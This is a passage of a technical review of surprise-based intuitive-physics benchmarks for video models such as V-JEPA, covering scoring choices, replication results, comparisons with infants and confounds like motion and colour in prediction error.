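With mean surprise, the single-video error corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62, close to the estimate of 0.65. The error on matched videos is 0.28%, far below the estimated 11%. This may be because the differences do not follow a normal distribution, since most are small but positive and a few are large. Lenient scoring may also lower the error. The test set's labels are private, and the benchmark's own software compares totals over whole sets, so the 0.28% probably reflects that more lenient rule.

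Mean surprise works better for comparing matched videos, while maximum surprise works better for judging single ones. When matched videos are compared, the mean adds up small differences over many windows, and the surprise common to both videos cancels out. In a single video, averaging dilutes a brief violation with several seconds of ordinary footage. The maximum depends only on the most surprising moment, which in an impossible video is often the violation. The maximum is less reliable for pairs because surprise may peak in both videos at the same harmless event, such as an object entering the scene, and comparing the peaks then reveals little about the violation.

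V-JEPA "detects" impossible events in the sense that, given two nearly identical videos, it almost always gives the impossible one the higher surprise score, with an error rate of 0.28%. This doesn't show that a high score on a single new video reliably signals an impossible event.

### Choices that raise or lower the score

Researchers must set the frame rate, window length and context length, as well as choose between mean and maximum. A higher frame rate shows motion more smoothly but shortens the time the window covers. Garrido and colleagues tried three frame rates and two window lengths on each benchmark, with five context lengths for each window. For V-JEPA they chose 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second for IntPhys, 16 at 5 per second for GRASP, and 32 at 6 per second for InfLevel-lab.

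On GRASP and InfLevel-lab, they then picked the context length that gave the highest accuracy, separately for each principle and each model. Bordes and colleagues warn that taking the best of many settings raises scores when the results are noisy. On one GRASP collision test with 128 pairs, for example, a model that guesses would score around 50%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the best of five independent runs would average about 55%. The inflation should be smaller for real context lengths because they are tested on the same videos, so their results are not independent.

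The untrained networks provide a rough check on the effect of choosing a context length. They averaged between 54% and 58% on five GRASP principles, but only 51% to 52% on IntPhys, where the minimum rule removes that choice. Garrido and colleagues attribute high scores by untrained networks on GRASP to accidental cues in the videos, but the choice of context length may also have raised them.

Garrido and colleagues give several reasons for their procedure. Most of the benchmarks have no validation set for choosing the settings. Making one would not help much, since scenes that test the same principle are so alike that the choice would leak information about the test videos. They also want to know whether a model has the necessary information at all, which calls for its best attainable score. On IntPhys, results on the public videos agree well with those on the private test set.

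These reasons support the claim that V-JEPA's predictions contain information about violations. They give weaker support for comparing V-JEPA with infants, because infants do not get a different test setting for each principle. Garrido and colleagues raised this point and repeated the tests with a fixed context of two frames for every principle and benchmark. V-JEPA's accuracy fell only slightly and stayed above chance. Among the benchmarks, GRASP was the most sensitive to context length, for both trained and untrained networks.

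A context of about a quarter of a second works surprisingly well. Garrido and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that projecting a visible object far ahead is easier for the predictor than recovering one from earlier in the context. If a red ball is visible in the two context frames, the prediction for the next 14 can still include it. If the ball appeared only at the start of a long context and then went out of sight, the predictor may leave it out.

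Bordes and colleagues face the same problem on IntPhys 2. They ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each group of videos. On the held-out set, they ran each model once with the settings that had worked best overall, so selection affects those results less. They also changed the procedure so that short windows cover the start of each video, because a model with a long context would otherwise make its first prediction late and might miss the impossible event. V-JEPA scored 52.96% on IntPhys 2 with the old procedure and 53.75% with the new one, so the change cannot explain its low score.

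### A figure that did not replicate

Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 on the public IntPhys videos with their own code. With a fixed context of two frames, the middle-sized model, ViT-H, reached a pairwise accuracy of 84.2%. With the minimum over context lengths, it reached only 70.0%, and the smallest and largest models fell below chance, at 45.0% and 48.9%.

Published results for V-JEPA models on IntPhys range from 87% to 98%. The 98% is for the original V-JEPA, so the fairer comparison is with V-JEPA 2 ViT-H, for which Bordes and colleagues report 87.2%, the best of several runs. The two-frame result is within three points of that figure, and the minimum-rule result is 17 points below it.

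Xie and Alanwar do not conclude that the published figures are wrong. They tried one window length and one frame rate, whereas Garrido and colleagues searched over several, and they used their version of the minimum rule only to compare their own models. They also compared each possible video with both impossible ones in its set, which gives 360 pairs, while Garrido and colleagues based their statistics on 60 pairs per principle, or 180 in all. Differences in hardware and software matter less, since re-running the same model on other machines changed its accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

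The scoring rule can also erase a difference between models, so an IntPhys score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. Xie and Alanwar trained one set of predictors on scenes in which nothing moves and another on scenes in which every object jumps to a random place in each frame. With two context frames, the predictors trained on still scenes scored 93.8% and the others 88.7%. Under the minimum rule, they scored 90.6% and 91.0%.

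### Scoring pixel predictors and language models

The same formula applies to VideoMAEv2, the pixel predictor in Garrido and colleagues' comparison, with the normalised pixels of each patch as the target. Pixel errors and feature errors are on different scales, so VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA can be compared only by pairwise accuracy or AUROC.

For some models, the researcher has to choose where to measure the error. Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video generator from NVIDIA, predicts compressed codes, which a decoder can turn back into images. When Bordes and colleagues tested it on IntPhys, it scored about 85% when they compared codes but only at chance when they compared pixels. A poor result in pixels therefore does not show that a model's predictions lack the relevant information.

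Multimodal language models answer questions about the videos, and the form of the question affects their results. Garrido and colleagues asked which of two videos was impossible and counted refusals as errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused in 10% to 15% of cases, for instance by answering that both videos were plausible. A model that refuses at this rate and otherwise guesses would score about 42% to 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. For Qwen2-VL, they could also see the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", which were often close to 50% each.

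GRASP and IntPhys 2 instead ask models about one video at a time. In GRASP, Jassim and colleagues use a yes-or-no question that includes a hint, such as a mention of the ball's trajectory. For IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues tried three wordings and several numbers of frames, and report each model's best run. Some models gave different answers to the same question even with random sampling turned off. The human participants in IntPhys 2 also judged single videos, so their scores and those of the language models come from a harder task than the pairwise comparison used to score V-JEPA.

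## What the surprise tests found

In tests by Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA gave the impossible video the higher surprise score in 98% of pairs on IntPhys (95% confidence interval 95–99%), 66% on GRASP (64–68%) and 62% on InfLevel-lab (60–63%). V-JEPA was the only model in their comparison that did significantly better than untrained networks on all three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly above the untrained networks.

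The size of V-JEPA's lead depends on the benchmark. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), an Apple paper on training feature predictors more efficiently, reports that VideoMAEv2 scored 59.4% on IntPhys, 61.3% on GRASP and 54.4% on InfLevel-lab. V-JEPA is almost 39 points ahead of VideoMAEv2 on IntPhys, but only 5 to 8 points ahead on the other two. The scores come from separate evaluations, so the smaller gaps are approximate. IntPhys has the plainest scenes and the most closely matched pairs, so a small increase in surprise is easiest to detect there.

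### Results by principle

To break the scores down, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA model, ViT-L, on tutorial videos from the HowTo100M collection, starting each copy from different random weights. They compared the five with 20 untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA, mean (standard deviation) | Untrained, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% (7.6) | 51.4% |
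| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% (6.2) | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% (7.8) | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% (7.8) | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% (6.1) | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% (3.0) | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% (2.4) | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% (2.4) | 54.3% |
| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | No significant gain | |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% (2.9) | 52.5% |
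| InfLevel-lab | Gravity, solidity | No significant gain | |

These models average about 85% on IntPhys, well below the larger model's 98%. Their scores also vary a good deal, even though the models differ only in their random initialization. The larger model's confidence intervals do not include this variation, because Garrido and colleagues computed them by resampling the results of a single trained network.

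V-JEPA does well on principles that concern one object at a time, such as permanence, and poorly on those where one object acts on another, such as solidity and collision. Colour constancy is an exception. It concerns a single object, but V-JEPA shows no significant gain on it, perhaps because the network's features leave out colour.

Garrido and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor results on object interactions, but they did not test any of them. The frame rate may be too low to capture the moment of contact, or collisions may be too rare in the training videos. A JEPA with several levels of prediction might be necessary, or a learner might have to handle objects itself.

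The evidence that V-JEPA doesn't understand solidity is also weaker than the table suggests. InfLevel-lab's solidity videos depend on an opening clip that the model cannot remember, so failing them reveals little about its grasp of physics. The remaining evidence comes from GRASP, where only two of the 16 tests involve solidity. With only five trained networks, a modest gain could easily miss statistical significance. The results therefore don't establish whether V-JEPA expects solid objects to block each other.

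### Events in plain view and behind a screen

Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with people on the private IntPhys test set, using judgments that Riochet and colleagues had collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. The larger V-JEPA model's error rate on matched videos was at most 0.56% in every condition. People's error rates ranged from 10%, for permanence violations in plain view, to 40%, for continuity violations behind a screen.

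This does not mean that V-JEPA understands objects better than adults do. Adults got 15% of the hidden permanence events wrong, more likely because of inattention or the artificial scenes than because they lack object permanence. On the photorealistic videos of IntPhys 2, people score above 96%.

Judging single videos is harder, and performance depends heavily on whether the violation happens in view. The table gives error rates (1 − AUROC), where 50% is chance. The score for both V-JEPA models is maximum surprise.

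| Violation | V-JEPA ViT-H | V-JEPA ViT-L | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, in view | 8.0% | 25.5% | 18% |
| Permanence, hidden | 28.1% | 47.8% | 30% |
| Shape constancy, in view | 11.9% | 29.9% | 22% |
| Shape constancy, hidden | 29.7% | 47.8% | 30% |
| Continuity, in view | 7.8% | 26.0% | 28% |
| Continuity, hidden | 43.9% | 49.0% | 47% |

A network can detect a ball vanishing in plain view from the change between one frame and the next, without keeping track of anything hidden. Object permanence in the developmental sense concerns hidden objects, such as a ball behind a screen. When the violation involves a hidden object, the smaller model performs close to chance and the larger one about as well as people. The larger model clearly outperforms people only when the violation happens in plain view.

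V-JEPA still responds to hidden violations, as its low error rates on matched videos show, but the response is too small to detect without comparing each video to its match.

Garrido and colleagues also found that conditions with hidden events that were hard for people tended to be hard for V-JEPA, but this does not show that the two solve the task in the same way. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared V-JEPA 2 with people on Physion, a benchmark that asks whether two objects will touch and is not a surprise test. V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% and people 74.2%, but agreement between the model and people was 0.48, compared with 0.91 among people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

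### What in the training matters

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA with different masks, videos and network sizes. The choice of mask made little difference. Hiding scattered tubelets instead of large blocks greatly harms action recognition, but it lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points. They conclude that predicting features matters more than the exact choice of what to hide.

The source of the training videos made a large difference to V-JEPA's IntPhys scores. Its usual training set combines three collections, and Garrido and colleagues trained on each separately. Training on HowTo100M, a collection of tutorials, gave the best scores. Kinetics-710, which shows activities such as playing basketball, also gave scores well above chance. The model stayed close to chance when trained on Something-Something v2, which contains short clips of people handling objects.

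HowTo100M is the largest of the three datasets, with about 15 years of video compared with three months for the other two together. To find out whether size explained its success, Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on random samples of its videos. Even with 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, pairwise accuracy stayed above 70% on every IntPhys principle. Something-Something v2 has more than 128 hours of video, in about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, so a shortage of footage can't fully explain its poor result. The clips may be too short or too alike. The poor result is also some evidence against the idea that V-JEPA mainly needs to see more interactions between objects, because the clips mostly show hands moving objects. But IntPhys doesn't test solidity or collision, so the experiment doesn't settle that question.

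In another experiment, the researchers kept every tutorial but used only a stretch from the middle of each. This hurt the model's performance more than dropping whole videos. Seeing a scene develop over several minutes seems to help more than seeing many different scenes for a few seconds each. The model still did well with 2% of the frames, about 2,579 hours of video.

The model trained on 128 hours of video needed little variety but still a great deal of training. Garrido and colleagues kept the amount of computation fixed, so every model processed the equivalent of about 30 years of video. The 128-hour model therefore went over its material roughly 2,000 times.

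Model size mattered least when the test used matched pairs of videos. A model with 115 million parameters still scored above 85% on IntPhys. Size made much more difference for single videos, as the gap between ViT-H and ViT-L in the table of error rates shows.

### A generative model that also passes

Bordes and colleagues measured 85.4% for NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos on the original IntPhys. This weakens the case, based on VideoMAEv2's low scores, that a model has to predict features rather than images. *Back to the Features* (2025), which presents a video predictor called DINO-world, reports even higher scores for Cosmos: 98.4% on permanence and 100% on both shape constancy and continuity, all above the scores it reports for V-JEPA.

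Cosmos predicts compressed codes, but Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors because the codes are used to generate images. The codes were not designed to leave out unpredictable detail, as V-JEPA's features can. Cosmos also trains directly on predicting the future, whereas VideoMAEv2 trains on filling in masked patches, and it is much larger than V-JEPA. Any of these differences could explain why Cosmos succeeds where VideoMAEv2 fails, so the comparison with VideoMAEv2 doesn't support a general conclusion about models that generate images.

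Cosmos does worse on other benchmarks, scoring 60.1% on GRASP and a below-chance 44.8% on the real footage of InfLevel-lab.

A second complication is that a network can pass IntPhys by predicting features that another network learned beforehand, even if that network learned them by reconstructing pixels. V-JEPA's encoder and its targets develop together during training, and Garrido and colleagues think this joint learning is part of why the method works. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Apple researchers instead trained one network to reconstruct pixels, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict the first one's features. The largest version they tested of this method, called SALT, scored 95.8% on IntPhys. DINO-world, which predicts the features of an image network called DINO, scored between 83% and 95% on the three IntPhys principles.

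### Newer models do not score higher

V-JEPA 2 was trained on roughly ten times as many videos as V-JEPA, yet Bordes and colleagues report that it scores lower on IntPhys, with 87.2% against 98.3%. On 180 pairs, that is 23 errors instead of 3. The table shows these results alongside others for the same family and competing models.

| Model | Reported by | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
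| V-JEPA ViT-H, retrained | Garrido and colleagues | 98% | 66% | 62% |
| V-JEPA ViT-H | *Back to the Features* | 89.4% | 73.0% | 59.9% |
| V-JEPA ViT-L | *Back to the Features* | 92.2% | 67.0% | 58.9% |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | Bordes and colleagues | 87.2% | – | – |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H, retrained | *Rethinking JEPA* | 88.5% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, retrained | *Rethinking JEPA* | 96.9% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
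| V-JEPA 2 ViT-B, retrained | *Rethinking JEPA* | 76.6% | 56.1% | 52.4% |
| SALT ViT-H | *Rethinking JEPA* | 95.8% | 58% | 58.2% |
| Cosmos 4B | *Back to the Features* | 99.5% | 60.1% | 44.8% |

The scores in the table show no consistent pattern by model generation or size. One V-JEPA 2 model reached 96.9%, while a larger one from the same experiment reached 88.5%. V-JEPA ViT-H scored 89.4% in *Back to the Features*, close to V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2's design may still affect its scores. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that its predictor does better on surprise tests with features from the middle of the encoder than with those from the last layers.

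Chance differences between training runs could account for much of the 11-point gap between V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. The five ViT-L models that Garrido and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of about 7 points per principle on IntPhys. If overall scores vary that much and follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same recipe will differ by about 8 points on average. Larger models may be more stable, and an average over three principles should vary a little less. Even so, with only one model of each compared, the gap is weak evidence that the newer method learned less about objects.

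### V-JEPA 2.1 on GRASP

*Time-JEPA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a GRASP score of only 50.7% for what it calls the "original V-JEPA". That model is actually the released V-JEPA 2.1 with about a billion parameters, so the figure does not contradict the 66% for the 2024 model. Li and colleagues also use a context of two frames throughout, but this probably explains only part of the gap, since the same restriction lowered the 2024 model's score only slightly.

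Li and colleagues tested whether physical measurements help a video model by training V-JEPA 2.1 further on video of driving, robots and people in motion. The model continued to predict hidden features, but its encoder also had to supply the information for estimating quantities such as a car's speed or the angle of a joint. A control model received the same further training on video without the measurements.

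| GRASP principle | V-JEPA 2.1 | Control | Time-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 56.5% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| Continuity | 55.1% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
| Colour constancy | 32.4% | 59.0% | 53.1% |
| Support | 100% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Inertia | 36.3% | 38.7% | 41.0% |
| Gravity | 42.5% | 44.2% | 46.3% |
| Solidity | 82.4% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| Collision | 0% | 1.6% | 10.9% |
| Average | 50.7% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

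V-JEPA 2.1 gets every support pair right and every collision pair wrong, so its 50.7% average doesn't reflect guessing, which would score near 50% on each principle. In all 128 collision pairs, the possible video produced the higher surprise, probably because the struck object moves off in the possible video but stays put in the impossible one, and a stationary object is easier to predict. The perfect support score may have an equally simple cause. Li and colleagues did not run untrained networks through their protocol, so it is also unclear how much of V-JEPA 2.1's 82% score on solidity comes from training.

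Time-JEPA scores higher than the control on six of the eight principles and 2.2 points higher overall. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and V-JEPA models vary enough between runs that a difference of this size could be due to chance. The largest gain is in collision, where the control got 2 of 128 pairs right and Time-JEPA got 14, which is still only about one in ten.

### IntPhys 2

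Bordes and colleagues report that all the models score close to chance on IntPhys 2. Only the predictive models had matched videos to compare.

| Model | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA ViT-H | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos 4B | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3% | 52.1% |
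| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.3% | 49.1% |
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA led VideoMAEv2 by nearly 39 points on IntPhys, but that lead has disappeared here. V-JEPA 2 does best, and its result on the main set is probably not just noise. The set contains 506 pairs, so a guessing model would score 50% with a standard error of 2.2 points, and V-JEPA 2 scored more than three standard errors above that. But this was its best result from about a dozen settings. Bordes and colleagues ran it once on the held-out set, where it scored 6.4 points above chance with a standard error of 3.8 points, which is suggestive at most.

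These figures are from 2025 and do not cover V-JEPA 2.1 or the multimodal models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do. Mur-Labadia and colleagues list no IntPhys 2 score among their headline results for V-JEPA 2.1. Researchers ran trained probes on IntPhys 2 in 2026, but a probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy isn't comparable with a surprise score. The most flexible probe in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reached 61% with V-JEPA 2.1's features, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports between 55% and 68% for every model it probed. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts new results for the held-out set.

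Broken down by principle and by camera, the accuracies vary widely:

| Principle | Camera | V-JEPA | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Fixed | 63.5% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Permanence | Moving | 67.7% | 57.4% | 99.3% |
| Immutability | Fixed | 51.9% | 55.8% | 97.1% |
| Immutability | Moving | 56.4% | 58.7% | 90.4% |
| Continuity | Fixed | 50.0% | 57.7% | 99.0% |
| Continuity | Moving | 57.4% | 75.0% | 94.4% |
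| Solidity | Fixed | 50.0% | 46.2% | 96.2% |
| Solidity | Moving | 52.1% | 58.5% | 95.2% |

Bordes and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers, because the subsets are small and each figure is the best of several settings. The percentages for the fixed camera are consistent with subsets of 52 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Most entries are within two standard errors of chance.

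The 75% for continuity with a moving camera is harder to dismiss. It is consistent with 51 correct answers out of 68, about four standard errors above chance, so V-JEPA 2 may really be sensitive to something in those scenes. But if it had a general expectation of continuity, it should have scored higher than 58% with a fixed camera. The fixed-camera and moving-camera scenes differ somewhat, which Bordes and colleagues suggest as a reason both V-JEPA models did better when the camera moved.

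Photorealistic scenery can't be the main reason that models that almost solved IntPhys do so badly here. Bordes and colleagues sorted the videos by difficulty, from simple places with brightly coloured shapes to realistic objects against complex backgrounds. V-JEPA 2 scored 54.0% on the easy videos, 58.5% on the medium ones and 59.4% on the hard ones. V-JEPA also did slightly better on the hard videos than on the easy ones. The easy set has only about 50 pairs, so these differences may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the models do better when the scenery is plain.

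Limited memory is a better candidate explanation, because objects in IntPhys 2 often stay hidden for longer than V-JEPA's window covers. Quentin Garrido gives this explanation for V-JEPA 2 in Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025). It also fits the earlier IntPhys results, in which V-JEPA did much worse on hidden events than on visible ones when it had to judge videos one at a time. A test that varied only how long the object stays hidden would check this more directly.

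### Training on a child's view

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) took up the suggestion to train V-JEPA on what infants see. They used SAYCam, a set of videos from head cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 472 hours of video record the children's view at home as they crawl, sit or are carried.

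Su and colleagues tested the resulting model on the main set of IntPhys 2, where it scored 50%. Of the three other models they ran for comparison, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, a VideoMAE model trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and Garrido and colleagues' V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that a learner may also need information about its own movements and actions.

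The experiment gives little support to that conclusion. With 506 pairs, scores between 50% and 54% are hardly distinguishable from one another or from chance. If a model trained on over a million hours of video also fails the test, the SAYCam model's failure can't be attributed to what the children's cameras recorded. The original IntPhys would have been more informative. The 128-hour tutorial model scores above 70% there on every principle, so a deficit caused by the children's video would have been visible. But Su and colleagues also trained for only 12,000 steps, instead of the 60,000 in the procedure they adapted, to avoid overfitting on so little video. A weak result on IntPhys could therefore have come from either the video or the shorter training.

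They note as a further limitation that SAYCam contains only a small part of what a child sees. They also noticed that the surprise curves of the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same throughout, even in pairs the models got right. Small accidental differences can then decide which video gets the higher average surprise. This may partly explain why Su and colleagues measured 52% for V-JEPA 2, while Bordes and colleagues reported 57.5%.

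### Does core knowledge have to be built in?

Garrido and colleagues use V-JEPA as an existence proof to argue that intuitive physics does not require built-in core knowledge. Untrained V-JEPA networks score close to chance on IntPhys, so training on ordinary video must account for the trained networks' higher scores. A general learning method can therefore acquire whatever is needed to pass the test.

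The built-in alternative did worse than V-JEPA on this test. Riochet and co-workers had earlier built a system that relied on masks marking the objects. On matched videos in the private test set, its error rate ranged from 12% for permanence to 41% for continuity, while V-JEPA's was below 1%.

These results show that a general-purpose learner can get this far from video alone. Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told Quanta Magazine that the demonstration of learnability was compelling, and that "you don't have to come with all these innate priors". The results contribute to the debate over innate knowledge, since a common reason for believing in it is that it is hard to see how infants could learn so much so early.

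But the inference covers only the principles that V-JEPA has learned, and solidity is not clearly one of them. Infants of four and a half months pass the drawbridge test, which depends on solidity, but so far no surprise test has convincingly shown that a V-JEPA model would expect the screen to stop. A nativist could accept that permanence can be learned in simple scenes and still argue that learning solidity requires some innate knowledge.

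V-JEPA's success doesn't show whether infants learn these principles. Natural selection could have built in the same expectations that V-JEPA learns from tutorial videos. Some of the evidence for core knowledge comes from experiments on chicks, which Garrido and colleagues cite. These experiments test what animals can do with very little experience, so what a neural network can learn doesn't weaken that evidence.

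The training data also differ from an infant's experience. The amount is realistic, since an infant awake ten hours a day accumulates 128 hours of visual experience in less than two weeks. But unlike an infant, the model sees the same hours 2,000 times. The adults who film tutorials also point the camera at the objects that matter and keep them in the frame, which may help the model pick out objects. An infant has to pick them out without that help, whether it learns to or is born able to.

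Finally, the inference assumes that a higher prediction error reflects a violated expectation about objects. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA lacks "a proper encoding of uncertainty". Unlike ADEPT, which works with probabilities, V-JEPA makes a single prediction with no estimate of its uncertainty. Its error can therefore be as high for an ordinary but unforeseeable event as for a ball that disappears.

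## What changes prediction error besides impossible events

A ball that vanishes while rolling is hard to predict, but so is a dog that runs into the room. If V-JEPA's prediction error rises in both cases, a high error may mean only that the video was hard to predict. At least four other things could change the error: the amount of motion, the colours and lighting, the content of a still picture, and events that are possible but unforeseeable.

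Bordes and colleagues rendered one IntPhys 2 scene several times with small random variations and plotted V-JEPA's error over time. The error fell while only the screen was moving, then rose at an ordinary event, when a ball entered and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. The model's context was long enough to include the ball, but the ball had last been visible almost 200 frames earlier.

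### A ball above a platform or a gap

Possible and impossible videos usually differ in how things move as well as in whether the physics is right, as in the GRASP collision videos. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated motion from physical possibility with computer-generated clips of a ball dropping towards a small platform. The platform is either solid or split by a gap under the ball. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling to a lower level. Each motion is possible with one platform and impossible with the other.

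| | Ball stops at platform height | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible. Higher error | Impossible. Lower error |
| Gap | Impossible. Higher error | Possible. Lower error |

The errors in the table are averages for the largest V-JEPA 2 model over 256 versions of the scene, which vary the ball's size, the timing, the camera position and the colours. Each clip lasts four seconds. The encoder received the first second, which ends about a fifth of a second before the ball reaches the platform, and the predictor predicted the other three. In each version, the stopping clip and the falling clip share that first second, so V-JEPA 2 makes the same prediction for both. The errors differ only because one ending is closer to that prediction. On average the fall was closer, even when the ball fell through a solid platform.

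Over the gap, the impossible clip had an error 0.0069 higher than the possible one. On the solid platform, its error was 0.0067 lower. To separate the two influences, suppose that stopping adds an amount m to the error, compared with falling, and that being impossible adds an amount v:

- Gap: v + m = 0.0069
- Solid platform: v − m = −0.0067

This gives m ≈ 0.0068 and v ≈ 0.0001. Nearly all of the difference comes from the motion, and the part due to impossibility is too small to distinguish from zero. The calculation is rough because it assumes stopping adds the same amount in both settings, even though the platform's appearance and shadows differ between them.

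The simplest explanation is that the predictor expects the ball to keep falling whatever is below it. This would produce the right ranking over a gap and the wrong one over a platform. It also fits the GRASP results of the original V-JEPA, which did well on support and gravity but showed no significant gain on solidity. If Hristov and colleagues had tested only the gap, V-JEPA 2 would have appeared to have learned that unsupported objects fall. But a stopped ball might also be harder to predict for some visual reason, such as its position in the frame, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

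Infants in the drawbridge experiment looked longer when a screen passed through a solid box, whereas V-JEPA 2's prediction error is lower when a ball passes through a solid platform. The V-JEPA 2 result is more direct evidence about solidity than the GRASP and InfLevel-lab scores, but it comes from one type of scene with a few cameras and colours.

### One threshold for every video

To flag faulty or strange videos by their prediction error, a user has to choose a threshold in advance. This works only if a given error means the same thing in one scene as in another, which a pair test never checks. AUROC doesn't measure how well the chosen threshold works either, because it summarises performance over all possible thresholds.

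Hristov and colleagues took the error threshold that worked best on 24 separate versions of the scene, about 0.486, and applied it unchanged to the 256 test versions.

| Setting | Possible clips wrongly flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 46% | 27% |
| Gap | 38% | 1% | 81% |
| Both | 69% | 23% | 54% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of impossible clips that the rule flags and the share of possible clips that it lets through. Flagging every clip would score 50%. Over both settings, the rule flags 76.8% of the impossible clips and lets through 31.1% of the possible ones, for a balanced accuracy of 53.9%. That is reliably above chance (95% confidence interval 52.1% to 55.8%), but the rule wrongly flags more than two-thirds of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball lands on the solid platform.

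A better threshold would not have helped much. On the solid platform, the AUROC is 0.083, so the error separates possible from impossible clips quite well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the rule would fix this setting but ruin the results over the gap, where the AUROC is 0.882. The AUROC for both settings together is 0.499, almost exactly chance.

The original V-JEPA did better than this on single IntPhys videos when the violation happened in full view, but those videos all share one simple visual style, and none of them tests solidity. The platform experiment shows that a threshold can fail completely for another principle, even when it is set and tested on the same type of scene.

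### Still frames, motion and colour

Physion++, a set of simulated videos made to test whether models can infer properties such as mass, contains no impossible events. Hristov and colleagues used 192 of its videos to find out what else changes the prediction error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model. They cut each video into 16-frame windows and made three still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame.

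Still versions of the windows, made by repeating a frame, had higher prediction error than the originals, by 0.028 on average, although a video in which nothing changes should be the easiest kind to predict. In the average video, about 84% of the original windows had error no higher than the mean of their still versions. Unfamiliarity doesn't obviously explain this, since V-JEPA 2's training included many motionless videos made from photographs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of motion, because repeating a frame changes which objects and positions the window shows.

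In *PhysForce*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a video generator with V-JEPA's prediction error as part of the reward, so more predictable videos get a higher reward. They warn that the generator can exploit this by producing videos in which nothing moves, which have low error, or videos in which visual artefacts create the motion. They therefore exclude videos with too little or too much motion, unstable frames or poor picture quality before applying the reward.

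The two groups compute the error differently, which may explain the conflict. Xu and colleagues encode only the context frames before predicting the rest. In Hristov and colleagues' Physion++ test, the encoder processed all 16 frames before the software selected the features of the 12 context frames, so those features could already contain information about the four frames to be predicted. They note this and say their Physion++ results apply only to this way of scoring. The problem does not affect their platform experiment, where the encoder received only the first second of video.

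In ordinary moving clips, prediction error tends to rise with motion. In an earlier analysis of ten Physion++ videos, Hristov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a window's error and the average change in its pixels from frame to frame, so motion measured this way accounts for about 36% of the variation in error. The window with the highest error in each video contained substantial motion, but six of the ten videos also had a nearly motionless window with a high error. Even after subtracting an allowance for motion, the error would therefore not measure impossibility alone.

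Colour and brightness also affect the error, though less. Shifting all the colours in a window by about 30 degrees on the colour wheel lowered the error by 0.0031, and darkening every frame by a fifth lowered it by 0.0027, although neither change affects how the objects move. Making the same changes in only the last four frames, so that the colours shifted or the scene darkened partway through, produced no clear change in the error. A person would find that sudden change much stranger than a video that is slightly darker throughout. In two of the three scene types, the lasting colour shift lowered the error more than the sudden one, but in the collision videos it lowered the error slightly less.

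In a small pilot with eight computer-generated scenes, Hristov and colleagues directly compared changes in appearance and physics. They either changed an object's hue by 120 degrees after the first second or moved the object upwards by a quarter of its diameter. They could not distinguish the effects of the two changes on prediction error. Eight scenes are too few to show that the effects are equal, and a sudden colour change itself violates colour constancy. But the result does show that it is hard to infer the cause of a rise in error from its size.

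### Magic tricks

Filmed magic tricks can be used to test models on real footage instead of computer graphics, and people have rated how surprising the tricks are. Xie and Alanwar used three collections of these films to test whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error rises at the moments people find surprising. At those moments, the error of all three model sizes was indistinguishable from the error predicted from the amount of motion in the picture.

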